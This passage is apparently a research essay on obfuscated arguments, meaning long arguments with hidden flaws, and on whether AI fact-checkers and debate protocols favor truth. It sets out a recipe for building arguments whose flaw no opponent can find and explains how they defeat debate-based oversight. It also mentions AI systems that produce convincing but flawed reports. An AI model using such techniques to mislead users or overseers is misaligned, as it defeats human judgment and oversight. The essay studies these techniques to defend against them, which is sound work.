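# Obfuscated arguments and whether AI reasoning aids can favor truth

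## What it means for a reasoning aid to favor truth

A reasoning aid is an AI tool that helps people judge claims. Fact-checkers are the most familiar kind. Others map arguments, stage debates between AI systems, help groups deliberate, or forecast events. Their builders often expect these tools to help true claims more than false ones. In *AI for epistemics* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, stated an ambitious version of this expectation, in which society reaches a point where it is easier to find out what is true than to lie. Long arguments challenge this expectation because a conclusion that rests on hundreds of steps can be false even when nobody, including its author, can say which step is wrong.

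Suppose a city councillor receives a 200-step analysis concluding that a proposed congestion charge will pay for itself in six years. The steps include traffic counts, guesses about how many drivers will switch to the bus, and figures from other cities. The councillor is not a transport economist and asks a tool whether the analysis is right. The tool can easily look up the traffic counts and redo the sums, but dozens of the steps are much harder to check, such as whether drivers in this city will respond as drivers elsewhere did. So the tool checks 20 steps picked at random and finds nothing wrong. If exactly one of the 200 steps is flawed, this kind of check misses it 90% of the time, and the councillor gets the same reassuring report as if the analysis were correct.

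A reader who commented on *AI for epistemics* described a similar problem. The commenter could not get a trustworthy answer from an AI about whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field were reasonable, even though AI systems were improving fast in mathematics and programming, where feedback is easy to get. This is only one person's experience, but what people can expect from a reasoning aid depends a great deal on how quickly errors show up in the kind of question they ask it.

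### Asymmetric weapons

A well-known source for the idea that some methods of persuasion favor the truth is *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He was replying to two articles on political persuasion, which held that facts and logic had failed to move people and that storytelling or emotional appeals might do better. Alexander objected that these methods work for anyone. A public health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, but a tobacco company can also film a man whose cancer came from asbestos and who recovered thanks to research the company paid for. If the two films are equally well made, they will be equally convincing, whatever the facts about smoking. Alexander called such methods symmetric weapons and included violence and rhetoric among them. Someone who relies on them wins about half the time, and only by coincidence.

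Alexander argued that logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon", stronger in the hands of the good side than the bad, because the good side can bring better evidence and because logic "when done right" proves only true things. He limited this advantage to ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and allowed that such conditions may never occur. Even his minimum standards for a real debate are strict. Two people must talk to each other, both want to be there, respect each other, admit that they may be wrong, and agree on what the question is, with no audience to play to. By that standard, he thought the 2016 American election had involved almost no debate.

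A reasoning aid seldom works in those conditions. Whoever wrote the congestion analysis is absent, may not be charitable, and may have hired an AI system to make the case as convincing as possible. The condition "when done right" is also hard to check for a long argument. A reader can confirm that a five-step proof was done right by going through it, but checking 200 steps, many of them matters of judgment, may take more work than anyone is willing to do, and good will on both sides does not reduce that work.

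The metaphor has spread to people who design tools. *Citations needed*, a proposal for a shared knowledge base, quotes Alexander's passage to support its case. But according to the summary in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, Davis Kingsley pointed out that a method can be asymmetric in favor of the wrong side. Someone therefore has to establish which side each tool favors.

### From weapons to a measurement

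In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden made the metaphor more quantitative by proposing to track "asymmetric persuasion", or how capable an AI is of persuading people of true things compared with how capable it is of persuading them of anything. He wanted the first to be high relative to the second. A footnote in a copy of the post cites Alexander's essay for the underlying distinction.

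One existing test comes close to this measure. In "Web of Lies", a person talks with a model about a question that has two possible answers, and reports before and after the conversation which answer seems right and how confident they are. The model argues for the correct answer in some conversations and for the incorrect one in others. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on one of its open language models, gives results for 100 participants. The model was more persuasive when it told the truth than when it lied, as earlier models had been, and it was much worse than a human baseline at persuading people of the wrong answer. Finnveden wondered whether training for honesty had made such models poor liars. Rohin Shah, who worked on the original test, told him that, as far as he knew, the team had had no trouble getting the model to lie.

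There is therefore some evidence of an asymmetry in favor of truth, though it comes from models that are now two years old and from questions with two short answers. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) suggests a plausible reason for the asymmetry. People respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and true claims have more and better evidence behind them. As its title indicates, however, the paper gives no reason to think this protects people from a model instructed to mislead them. The explanation also assumes that people can tell a strong argument from a weak one, which is hard to do in a 200-step analysis.

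### Soundness and completeness

A tool is truth-asymmetric if it helps the true conclusion more than the false one when both sides have equal skill and make equal effort. This condition excludes Alexander's coincidences. For example, a fact-checking service may seem to favor truth only because honest people use it more, or because nobody has yet tried hard to fool it. To test for truth-asymmetry, one would give equally able advocates the same time and the same AI systems, assign some to true conclusions and others to false ones, and compare how much the tool helps each group.

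Write *t* for the chance that a tool endorses a true conclusion when a competent advocate argues for it, and *f* for the chance that it endorses a false conclusion when someone argues for that with the same skill and effort. The tool is truth-asymmetric when *t* is larger than *f*. (Some tools give no verdict and only annotate a text. For those, *t* and *f* can stand for the chance that the reader ends up believing the conclusion.)

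The two chances correspond to what theorists of computation call completeness and soundness. Completeness means endorsing a true conclusion when someone argues for it honestly and competently, so it requires a high *t*. Soundness means seldom endorsing a false conclusion, even when someone argues for it cleverly, so it requires a low *f*.

| | The tool endorses the conclusion | The tool does not endorse it |
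|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is true | Right result; completeness requires it | Missed truth; a failure of completeness |
| The conclusion is false | False endorsement; a failure of soundness | Right result; soundness requires it |

Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A tool that endorses nothing is perfectly sound because it never endorses a falsehood, and a tool that endorses everything is perfectly complete. Both are useless to the councillor because they give the same response to every analysis, so *t* equals *f*.

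How much an endorsement should change a reader's confidence depends on the ratio of *t*, the share of true conclusions the tool endorses, to *f*, the share of false conclusions it endorses. Take a reader who starts out thinking a conclusion is as likely to be true as false. If *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3, an endorsement should raise the reader's confidence from 50 to 75 percent, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. A more cautious tool might have a *t* of 0.2 and an *f* of 0.02. Its endorsement should raise confidence to about 91 percent, but it will rarely give one, and when it doesn't, confidence should fall only to about 45 percent. Which tool is better depends on how harmful a wrong endorsement is compared with a missed truth.

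*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which one AI system argues for a conclusion and a second estimates the probability of each step. The paper proves completeness and soundness under stated assumptions. If all the available arguments for a true conclusion are too delicate to distinguish under these rules from arguments for a false one, the rules reject them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some completeness to keep soundness.

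A reasoning aid that is sound in theory also doesn't help a reader who trusts a different tool. Forethought's *AI for AI for epistemics* predicts that, as AI does more of the work of building these tools, the hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones.

### How a tool might favor truth

Designers have proposed several ways to push *t* above *f*, and many tools would combine them.

- A tool can break a conclusion into steps and check some or all of them. In the "provenance tracing" of Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a reader could open any claim and follow it back through citations to the original data.
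- Developers can hold the AI itself to accurate statements. The same piece describes a "pedantic mode", in which a model avoids any sentence that a careful reader could take in a false sense.
- A second AI can act as an opponent and search the argument for its weakest point.
- A second AI can instead estimate how probable each step is, without having to name the flawed one.
- A tool can rely on readers' agreement. On the social network X, a community note appears under a post once a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful.
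- A tool can use track records, comparing a speaker's past claims with primary sources and past predictions with what happened.

Having an opponent attack the argument is the approach with the most developed theory. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge who knows less than they do decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Each system tries only to win. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of attack and defense that two strong players chose, and that line serves as evidence about all the other possible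 arguments. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues thought experiments would have to test in each setting.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few flawed steps that neither side can locate with reasonable effort. The honest side may be sure that the conclusion is false but able to say only that any given step has a small chance of being flawed. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that people arguing for wrong answers to physics problems could often construct such arguments, and that a judge had great difficulty telling them from honest ones.

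A judge has difficulty telling an obfuscated argument from a sound one, because some true conclusions also need long arguments in which one mistake would be fatal. When the argument is sound, an honest advocate says that errors are unlikely, and a dishonest critic says that there must be one somewhere. When the argument is obfuscated, a dishonest advocate and an honest critic make the same two claims. Checking steps helps little, because every step the judge checks in the sound argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

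A plain lie is easier to deal with than an obfuscated argument because it can be traced to a specific statement. If the first system in the vacation debate had invented the passport problem, its opponent would have known which sentence to attack, and the judge could have looked at the passport. A debater making an obfuscated argument may not know which step is false and may believe each one is probably true, so an opponent looking for a deliberate falsehood may find none. Barnes and Christiano had countered other tricks, using a fixed format for claims and objections against evasive answers and a form of cross-examination against shifting definitions. The problem of obfuscated arguments remained because both fixes help the honest side press on a weak point it has already identified.

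A flood of weak claims exhausts people differently from an obfuscated argument. Each falsehood is easy to refute, but there are more of them than anyone has time to answer. A reader of Forethought's newsletter commented that such floods work less by making people believe the fakes than by making them conclude, correctly, that it is hard to tell what is true. The claims in a flood are also independent, so refuting one leaves the others in place. The steps of an obfuscated argument depend on each other, so a single refutation would bring down the conclusion, but finding the step to refute may take more work than building the whole argument did. A tool that answers claims quickly and in bulk is therefore a reasonable defense against a flood, but with an obfuscated argument it can answer 199 steps correctly, miss the flawed one, and leave the reader with a false conclusion.

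When a tool cannot distinguish honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, *t* and *f* are nearly equal for those arguments, whatever threshold its designers choose. If it endorses long arguments whose sampled steps hold up, it will endorse both kinds and lose soundness. If it endorses no long arguments, it will lose completeness on every question whose true answer needs one, which may well include the councillor's question about the congestion charge.

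## How an argument can contain a flaw that no one can find

Barnes and Christiano came across obfuscated arguments while watching people debate. Starting in 2019, their team at OpenAI asked two people who understood a physics problem to argue about it before a judge who did not. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other tried to win with a wrong one. The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than the people who use them. If a layperson could reliably learn the truth from two debating experts, the same debate rules might work for a person judging what AI systems say.

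### The debate experiments

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need understanding more than calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The team looked for questions that debaters could answer reliably, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single argument would settle. Some judges hired online were inattentive, so the team later screened for people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but missed at least one easy physics problem.

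In the first debates, people exchanged free text. Even able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer, so the team began changing the rules to fix one problem at a time.

The first problem was evasion. In a debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Under the revised rules, each side made a few short claims and objected to the other side's. One disputed claim then became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the narrow claim left at the end.

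Narrow claims made ambiguity worse. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, which does sink lower, if the opponent disputed the increase, or the ice together with the air if the opponent disputed the spilling. The team's remedy was to question a copy of the debater saved when it made the original statement, because that copy had no information about which meaning would later be convenient. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

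A dishonest debater could also make several true claims that were misleading together. The team therefore let the honest debater use the next round to dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

All these remedies assume that the honest debater knows where the weak point is. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, and found that this assumption can fail. She believed that, without friction, water must squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

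Barnes and colleagues considered letting the perpetual motion argument win because it was simpler and more compelling. They rejected this because the judge would have to weigh two large arguments against each other. They thought a method that reduced the dispute to one small claim was more likely to work on subjects the judge does not understand.

### A recipe for hiding a flaw

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano could describe how to produce such arguments on purpose. The debater starts with an answer to defend, true or false, and proceeds as follows.

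1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim would help to establish the answer if everyone accepted it, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend each of those two arguments in the same way, and repeat many times.

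The 50% probability in the first step is the main reason the opponent can't tell where the mistake is. The opponent would attack the subclaim if it were plainly false. If it were plainly true, the opponent would know that the mistake lay in the inference from the subclaim to the answer, and would attack that instead. At even odds, the opponent has no reason to prefer either target. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

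One of the team's physics questions was about a ball on a string. Suppose the ball circles a pole, and the string gets shorter as it winds around the pole. Ignoring gravity and friction, the ball keeps its speed because nothing adds or removes energy. A debater who must defend "it speeds up" could start by claiming that the ball's angular momentum about the pole stays constant, the same principle that makes skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms. The debater must then defend two claims: that angular momentum is constant, and that if it is constant, the ball must speed up. An opponent who relies on conservation of energy knows that one of these claims is wrong, but can't tell which from the energy argument.

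If the argument had only two claims, a physicist would soon find the flaw. The string pulls toward the edge of the pole, not its center, so the angular momentum falls. To make the flaw harder to find, the dishonest debater would support the subclaim with further subclaims about the direction of the pull or the thickness of the pole, choosing ones that are hard to settle.

Barnes and Christiano drew such arguments as trees of questions, in which the answers on one level should together imply the answer above. At the top of one tree, the conclusion "It speeds up" is supported by two subquestions, both answered "yes". They saw no easy way to find the mistakes other than checking every node, because at each early fork it was unclear which half contained the error. A reader noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had spread doubt equally over the parts, as someone would if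 they knew only that the conclusion was false.

Formal logic shows why the opponent may be unable to find the flaw. Let F be a false conclusion, and write A ⇒ F for "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. The debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both A and A ⇒ F. Exactly one of these must be false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then uses two more such statements, B to defend A and C to defend A ⇒ F. The argument now has four steps, and again exactly one is false.

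| A is | The other statement | The only false step |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each of the four steps has a one in four chance of being the false one. Another round doubles the number of steps, but still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and the chance that any particular step is false is less than 0.1%. The argument certainly contains an error, but the opponent cannot honestly express more than a faint doubt about any one step.

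The logic is secure, but the evidence that people can construct such arguments about physics is weaker. On AXRP, an interview podcast about AI safety research, Barnes said in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment or systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could become good at making them.

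### The number nobody can factor

In the physics debates, a better physicist might have found the flaw. Barnes and Christiano also gave an example in which finding the flaw would mean solving the famous problem of factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has found. In this example, two debaters disagree about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

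The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number has factors without finding them, and adds a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which. Anyone who could say which for every X could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range.

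The dishonest debater can answer in the same way, by insisting that the proof about the primality test contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge follows either argument down to a single small step, one debater says that the step is correct, and the other says that it is very probably correct but might not be. The step is always correct in the honest argument, and is wrong in the dishonest one only in the rare case that the judge has happened to find a factor.

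Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failing to find a factor is no evidence that the number has none. A judge could also learn to reject any argument that depends on a search like this. Barnes and Christiano expected the physics arguments to be harder to reject because they have no similar warning sign.

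An example from Barnes and colleagues uses ordinary estimation instead of cryptography. Suppose both debaters can count exactly how many entries in a short list have some property, but can only estimate the number in a long one. For one very long list, they know the true total. The dishonest debater claims a total that is eight too high, estimates the count for each half of the list, and adjusts both estimates so that they add up to the false total. Each estimate is now about four too high, an error too small for the honest debater's own estimates to reveal, so the honest debater has to choose which half to examine at random. After 20 such divisions, the list is in about a million pieces, and only about eight have a wrong count. When the debaters reach a piece short enough to count, the dishonest debater's figure for it is almost certainly correct. A forecast of revenue from a congestion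 charge, added up from estimates for many streets and hours, could hide an error in the same way.

### What the judge sees

In both the physics debates and the RSA example, the judge hears the same two claims whether the argument is sound or obfuscated, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest arguments as trees for comparison. Two of the trees had around 30 nodes each with less than half filled in. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed most about a step that one was almost 100% sure of and the other put at 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a point of physics. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

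Small doubts about each step of a long argument can add up to serious doubt about its conclusion. If an argument has 30 independent steps, each with a 96% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 29%. At 99% per step, it is 74%. A dishonest critic can therefore accept that each step of a sound argument is probably right and still reject the conclusion. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument has to say much the same thing, so a judge who cannot tell 96% from 99% in an unfamiliar field cannot tell which critic to believe.

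The judge could tell the two cases apart by knowing how easily the critic would have found an error if there had been one. In the RSA example, the honest debater can explain this. In the physics debates, errors may not be easy to find, or the honest debater may not know whether they are. Even a debater who does know may have learned it from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to turn into an argument for a layperson.

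### Signs that might give the argument away

Honest arguments can be as long as obfuscated ones, so length alone is not a reliable warning sign. In one of the iceberg problems, the honest argument had more than 20 nodes before any branch reached its end. Experts can be brief with each other because they share concepts such as buoyancy, but a debater facing a layperson has to build those concepts up from simpler claims, which makes the argument longer.

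Obfuscated arguments are also conjunctive, meaning the conclusion depends on every one of many steps. The honest physics arguments were conjunctive too, and an error in any of a large number of steps could have overturned them.

A third possibility is to ask whether the debater came to believe the conclusion through the argument it presents. Someone who follows the recipe did not. However, an honest expert may have reached the answer by a shortcut, such as the energy argument about the ball or a feel for similar problems. If the judge does not accept the shortcut, the expert has to construct a longer argument afterward. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more questions than they could settle in a reasonable time using steps a layperson can verify.

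Experts may still notice that something is odd. Barnes told AXRP that a long mechanical argument might look suspicious to her because energy arguments are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. People using a reasoning aid usually don't know what a reasonable argument looks like either.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the honest debater's only reason may be a sense, gained from solving many problems, that one approach gets messy and another stays clean. Such a sense can be reliable but hard to defend step by step.

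### Running out of patience

A truthful debater can lose even when no one is confused about where the flaw lies. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which both debaters know everything about the world and neither can lie. The world consists of a long list of features, and each argument reveals the value of one of them. The judge draws perfect conclusions from each revealed feature, but can consider only a limited number.

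Under these rules, some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage. Suppose a statement is true only if 20 features all have the value 1, and they all do. If each debater has ten turns, the honest one can reveal ten of the features. A judge who regards the other ten as coin tosses then gives the statement a chance of one in 1,024, although it is true. The dishonest debater only has to avoid mentioning the relevant features. The claim that a congestion charge will pay for itself may be of this type if it depends on many conditions holding at once. Kovařík and Carey proved that the debate leads to the truth when each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant features. With one turn fewer, the result can be as wrong as possible.

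A dishonest debater in the model can also stall by revealing a true fact that looks like a fatal problem, so that the honest side has to spend a turn on another true fact that resolves it. In the debate about Bali and Alaska, the slow passport was the apparent problem and the expedited service resolved it. If the dishonest side has many objections that each take several turns to answer, the judge may run out of patience and go with a first impression. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for failures like these by swapping the order in which the debaters speak. If the outcome changes a great deal, the debate is probably far from reliable.

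These problems arise because the judge has limited time, so a tool that can read far more than a person can should reduce them. They are also milder when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, such as the pros and cons of a car, where each argument shifts the judge's belief by its own weight and the order of speaking makes no difference. Reading more is a less practical remedy for an obfuscated argument, because the reader may have to go through nearly every step to find the flaw.

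### Bad loans in plain sight

Economists and computer scientists have found a similar problem in finance. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) studies a bank that sells derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on other assets, such as mortgages. In the basic model, the bank sorts its assets into pools and sells a product based on each pool. Each product pays a fixed amount unless too many assets in its pool default. Some classes of assets are "lemons", which always default. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect.

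If the bank fills the pools at random, the lemons spread out and do little harm. But the bank can put slightly too many lemons into some of the pools. In a pool of 100 assets, about ten extra lemons are enough to noticeably raise the risk of default. The bank keeps the rest of its assets in pools that look normal, and buyers who pay the usual price for the whole portfolio lose money.

Arora and colleagues assume that buyers can see exactly which assets are in every pool. A buyer with unlimited computing power could catch the bank by checking every possible group of asset classes for one that turns up too often in some set of products. A real buyer would have far too many groups to check. The task amounts to finding an unusually dense cluster of connections hidden in a random network, and many computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this. In some versions of the model,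 buyers cannot prove that the bank cheated even after they have lost their money.

A tool that cannot recognize obfuscated arguments cannot be both sound and complete. Similarly, buyers who cannot tell rigged products from honest ones have to pay the same for both, so they either overpay for the rigged ones or offer too little for the honest ones.

The result depends on an unproved conjecture about dense clusters, and it does not show that any bank did this. A rule that forced the bank to disclose the lemons would solve the problem because the bank knows where they are, but no such rule can help against a debater who does not know which step is false. Arora and colleagues found that, in their simple setting, one can design derivatives that a seller cannot rig. It may likewise be easier to require arguments in a form that makes errors visible than to search for errors in whatever form an advocate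 prefers.

### Honest mistakes and recognizable cases

A flaw can stay hidden without anyone trying to hide it. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have believed incorrect proofs for years. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the gap in 1890. The recipe does not require dishonesty either, because the answer it starts from may be true. A consultant who believes in the congestion charge might choose, at every uncertain point, a plausible assumption that supports it, and an AI system that has learned to produce convincing reports could do the same. The resulting flaws would be as hard to find as deliberate ones.

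A more hopeful view is that people can build obfuscated arguments only in particular circumstances, which a judge could learn to recognize. Whoever builds such an argument must spread the chance of error thinly over a great many steps. This is easy with factoring because finding a factor takes a lot of work, and a long search that fails may yield almost nothing. But on many everyday questions, extra work gradually improves the answer. If an adviser names one hotel as the best in town, an opponent with more time can often find a better one. On such questions, a judge could give each side extra time in turn and see whether the answer changes.

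So far this is a conjecture. One could test it by trying to build an obfuscated argument against a correct proof, such as the proof that a primality test works, and seeing what makes this difficult. Barnes and Christiano wanted to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. Their physics trees are evidence against the hopeful view, because they contain no famous hard problem that a judge would recognize as a warning. They would be stronger evidence if independent physicists had searched them for the flaws and failed.

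## Tools that break a claim into parts and check the parts

Dividing an argument into steps and checking them is the most direct way to look for a hidden flaw, and many automated fact-checkers already do it. This works well for finding a false statement that anyone can look up. But with an obfuscated argument, the tool has to reach the flawed step among hundreds of sound ones and then recognize it as flawed.

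### From a text to a verdict

Most of these fact-checkers work in four stages.

1. Extract the claims. A language model splits the text into short statements that each make one assertion.
2. Retrieve sources. The tool searches the web or a fixed collection of documents for passages about each statement.
3. Judge each claim. A model compares the statement with the passages and labels it true, false or unverified.
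4. Combine the verdicts. The tool turns the labels into a score or a verdict for the whole text.

*CREDENCE* (2026), a paper about splitting claims into parts, gives the example of a report that the prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8%. A search for the whole sentence may find nothing that covers both halves. A tool that splits the sentence can look for the announcement in the news and the unemployment rate in official statistics, and it can report that one half is true and the other false.

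FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) were influential early systems of this type. SAFE ran web searches on each statement. Later tools adapt the method to particular fields. *VetScore* (2026), for example, describes a checker for long answers to veterinary questions. The checker splits an answer into claims, verifies them against sources, and combines the results into a score that accounts for risk.

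How a tool combines its verdicts matters a great deal for long arguments. A score of 99.5% fairly describes an encyclopedia article that makes 200 separate statements, 199 of them true. But an argument with the same score may fail completely if its 200 statements are steps toward the conclusion that a congestion charge will pay for itself. The tool therefore needs to record which statements depend on which others. Even then, a set of accurate statements can mislead as a whole.

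### Maps and highlights

An argument map is a diagram in which lines connect each claim to the claims that support or oppose it. Forethought's sketch of provenance tracing describes how AI could build something similar for ordinary documents. Software would break each document into claims and tag each one as new or cited, and as fact or opinion. It would follow citations back to their origin and estimate likely connections where an author gave no citation. It would calculate a reliability score from the quality of the sources at each level, adjusting for conflicts of interest and for papers that cite each other in a circle. Readers could see a one-screen summary of why each claim seems reliable or contested.

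Such a map would help the councillor with part of the congestion analysis. Suppose the analysis takes its figure for drivers who will switch to the bus from a newspaper article, which got it from the consultant who wrote the analysis. The map would reveal this circular sourcing. But a figure with a good source may still not apply in a different city. In an obfuscated argument, every figure could have a good source while the flaw lies in one of the inferences between them. The advocate created those inferences for this argument, so they have no source to trace.

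Forethought saw no obvious technical obstacle to building the system but warned that errors could accumulate when models work on the output of other models. If a claim depends on a chain of ten citations, a model that assesses each link correctly 95% of the time gets the whole chain right only about 60% of the time.

In a second sketch, rhetoric highlighting, software would mark suspicious sentences while people read or write. It would extract a text's explicit and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from the works it cites, and run classifiers trained to recognize problems such as loaded language, selective quotation and buried assumptions. It would then estimate how serious each problem is and choose which ones to show, so that readers don't get too many warnings. Forethought suggests starting with simple products, such as a button that checks a citation against the text of the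 cited paper.

An obfuscated argument contains buried assumptions, even if it has no loaded language or selective quotation, so the software might flag the flawed step. But in a 200-step forecast, the software might also flag dozens of other assumptions, and it would have no basis for ranking the flawed one as more serious.

Forethought also estimated what constant highlighting would cost. Someone who reads 30 pages in an hour covers about 600 sentences. If the software calls a language model five times per sentence and each call uses 1,000 tokens (word fragments), an hour of reading uses three million tokens. At late-2025 prices, that cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Forethought considered this too expensive for most private reading but worthwhile for texts that are important or widely read. This expense is one reason to check only a sample.

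### What a spot check can establish

In his 2024 post for Forethought, Finnveden hoped that people could become more skeptical of unsupported AI statements while still believing those backed by a "spot-checked decomposed argument". An AI would lay out its argument in steps, and people or other AI systems would check some of them. An AI that expects random checks has a reason not to include steps it knows to be false. This doesn't help if the AI doesn't know which step is false, as can happen with an obfuscated argument.

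How much a spot check can establish depends on how many steps must be flawed for the conclusion to fail. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the checker picks steps at random and recognizes every flawed step it picks.

| Flawed steps among the 1,000 | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 950 |
| 10 | 18% | about 260 |
| 100 | 88% | 29 |

In the first row, the chance of including the one flawed step equals the share of steps checked. Twenty checks cover 2% of the argument, so they have a 2% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires checking 95% of the steps. In the last row, each check has about a 90% chance of landing on a sound step, so the chance that all 20 do is about 0.9^20, or 12%.

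If a share *p* of an argument's steps is flawed, a checker needs about 3/*p* checks for a 95% chance of finding a flaw. For a long argument, this number hardly depends on the length. If a tenth of the steps are flawed, it takes about 30 checks whether the argument has 1,000 steps or a million.

Spot checks can therefore work for an argument that is either small enough for the checker to go through nearly every step or robust, meaning that the conclusion stays true unless a large share of the steps is wrong. If the checker finds no flaws in a sample of a robust argument's steps, there are probably too few flaws to overturn the conclusion. Obfuscated arguments are neither small nor robust. In the 1,024-step logical argument from the previous section, 20 checks would find the one false step about 2% of the time.

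Small doubts add up, even if someone checks every step. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 37%. For 95% confidence in the whole argument, each step would have to be about 99.95% certain. A checker can reach that level for sums and quotations, but rarely for guesses about how drivers will behave.

It can also be hard to show that an argument is robust. Suppose a forecast adds up the expected revenue from 1,000 streets and predicts a large surplus. Errors on a few streets would not matter much. But if every estimate relies on the same assumption about how drivers respond to prices, one mistake in that assumption makes all 1,000 estimates wrong. Random checks will certainly land on wrong estimates, but they will reveal nothing if they only test whether each estimate follows from the assumption. (Robustness is different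 from the stability of a stable argument, which concerns small errors in the probabilities of steps.)

Finnveden's hope is therefore reasonable for arguments written to be small or robust. For other arguments, a spot check that finds no errors provides little evidence that the argument is sound. He also proposed experiments on which kinds of arguments and decompositions help people reach the truth on hard-to-verify questions, including tests in which a team tries to make an AI as subtly misleading as possible. An obfuscated argument with a known flaw would be a good test case for spot checks.

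### Errors from the splitting

The arithmetic also assumes that the tool checks the argument's actual steps. *VetScore* reports a manual review of how a model split 120 randomly chosen segments into claims. Eleven of the splits, or 9%, had problems. Five slightly changed the meaning of the original, three left some of it undivided, two contained a word such as "it" without showing what it referred to, and one produced uninformative claims. The reviewers found no invented or missing claims. When they corrected the faulty splits and reran the checker, the scores of the affected segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments.

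These errors are minor for a fact-checker that reports an average, but they matter more when a single step can decide the conclusion. If a tool slightly changed the meaning of five in every 120 steps, it would check the wrong statement about 40 times in a 1,000-step argument. An argument for a false conclusion may also depend on small shifts in meaning, as with the two senses of "the iceberg" in the physics debates. A tool that rewords each step could hide such a shift or introduce one.

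Some splitting errors favor whoever is making the claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) analyzes misclassified claims and describes a recurring pattern in which the model failed to split a multi-part claim, then accepted the whole claim on evidence for only some of its parts. Such errors raise *f*, the chance that a tool endorses a false conclusion. An advocate could exploit them by attaching a doubtful assertion to a well-documented one.

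Asking the model to repair its own splits does not always help. *CREDENCE* notes that a model can create new compound claims while fixing old ones. It also criticizes the common method of scoring splits by counting the words they share with a reference answer, because this penalizes a model for correctly replacing "large" with "big". Published scores may therefore understate how well models split claims.

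### Errors from the checking

Results conflict on whether splitting a claim improves the final verdict. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that the results differed because of the evidence given to the model for each part. They split 399 complex rumours, posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, into 1,169 parts. Annotators labeled each part and marked the sentences in news articles that supported the label. The researchers then asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, whether each rumour was true or false, leaving out unresolved rumours.

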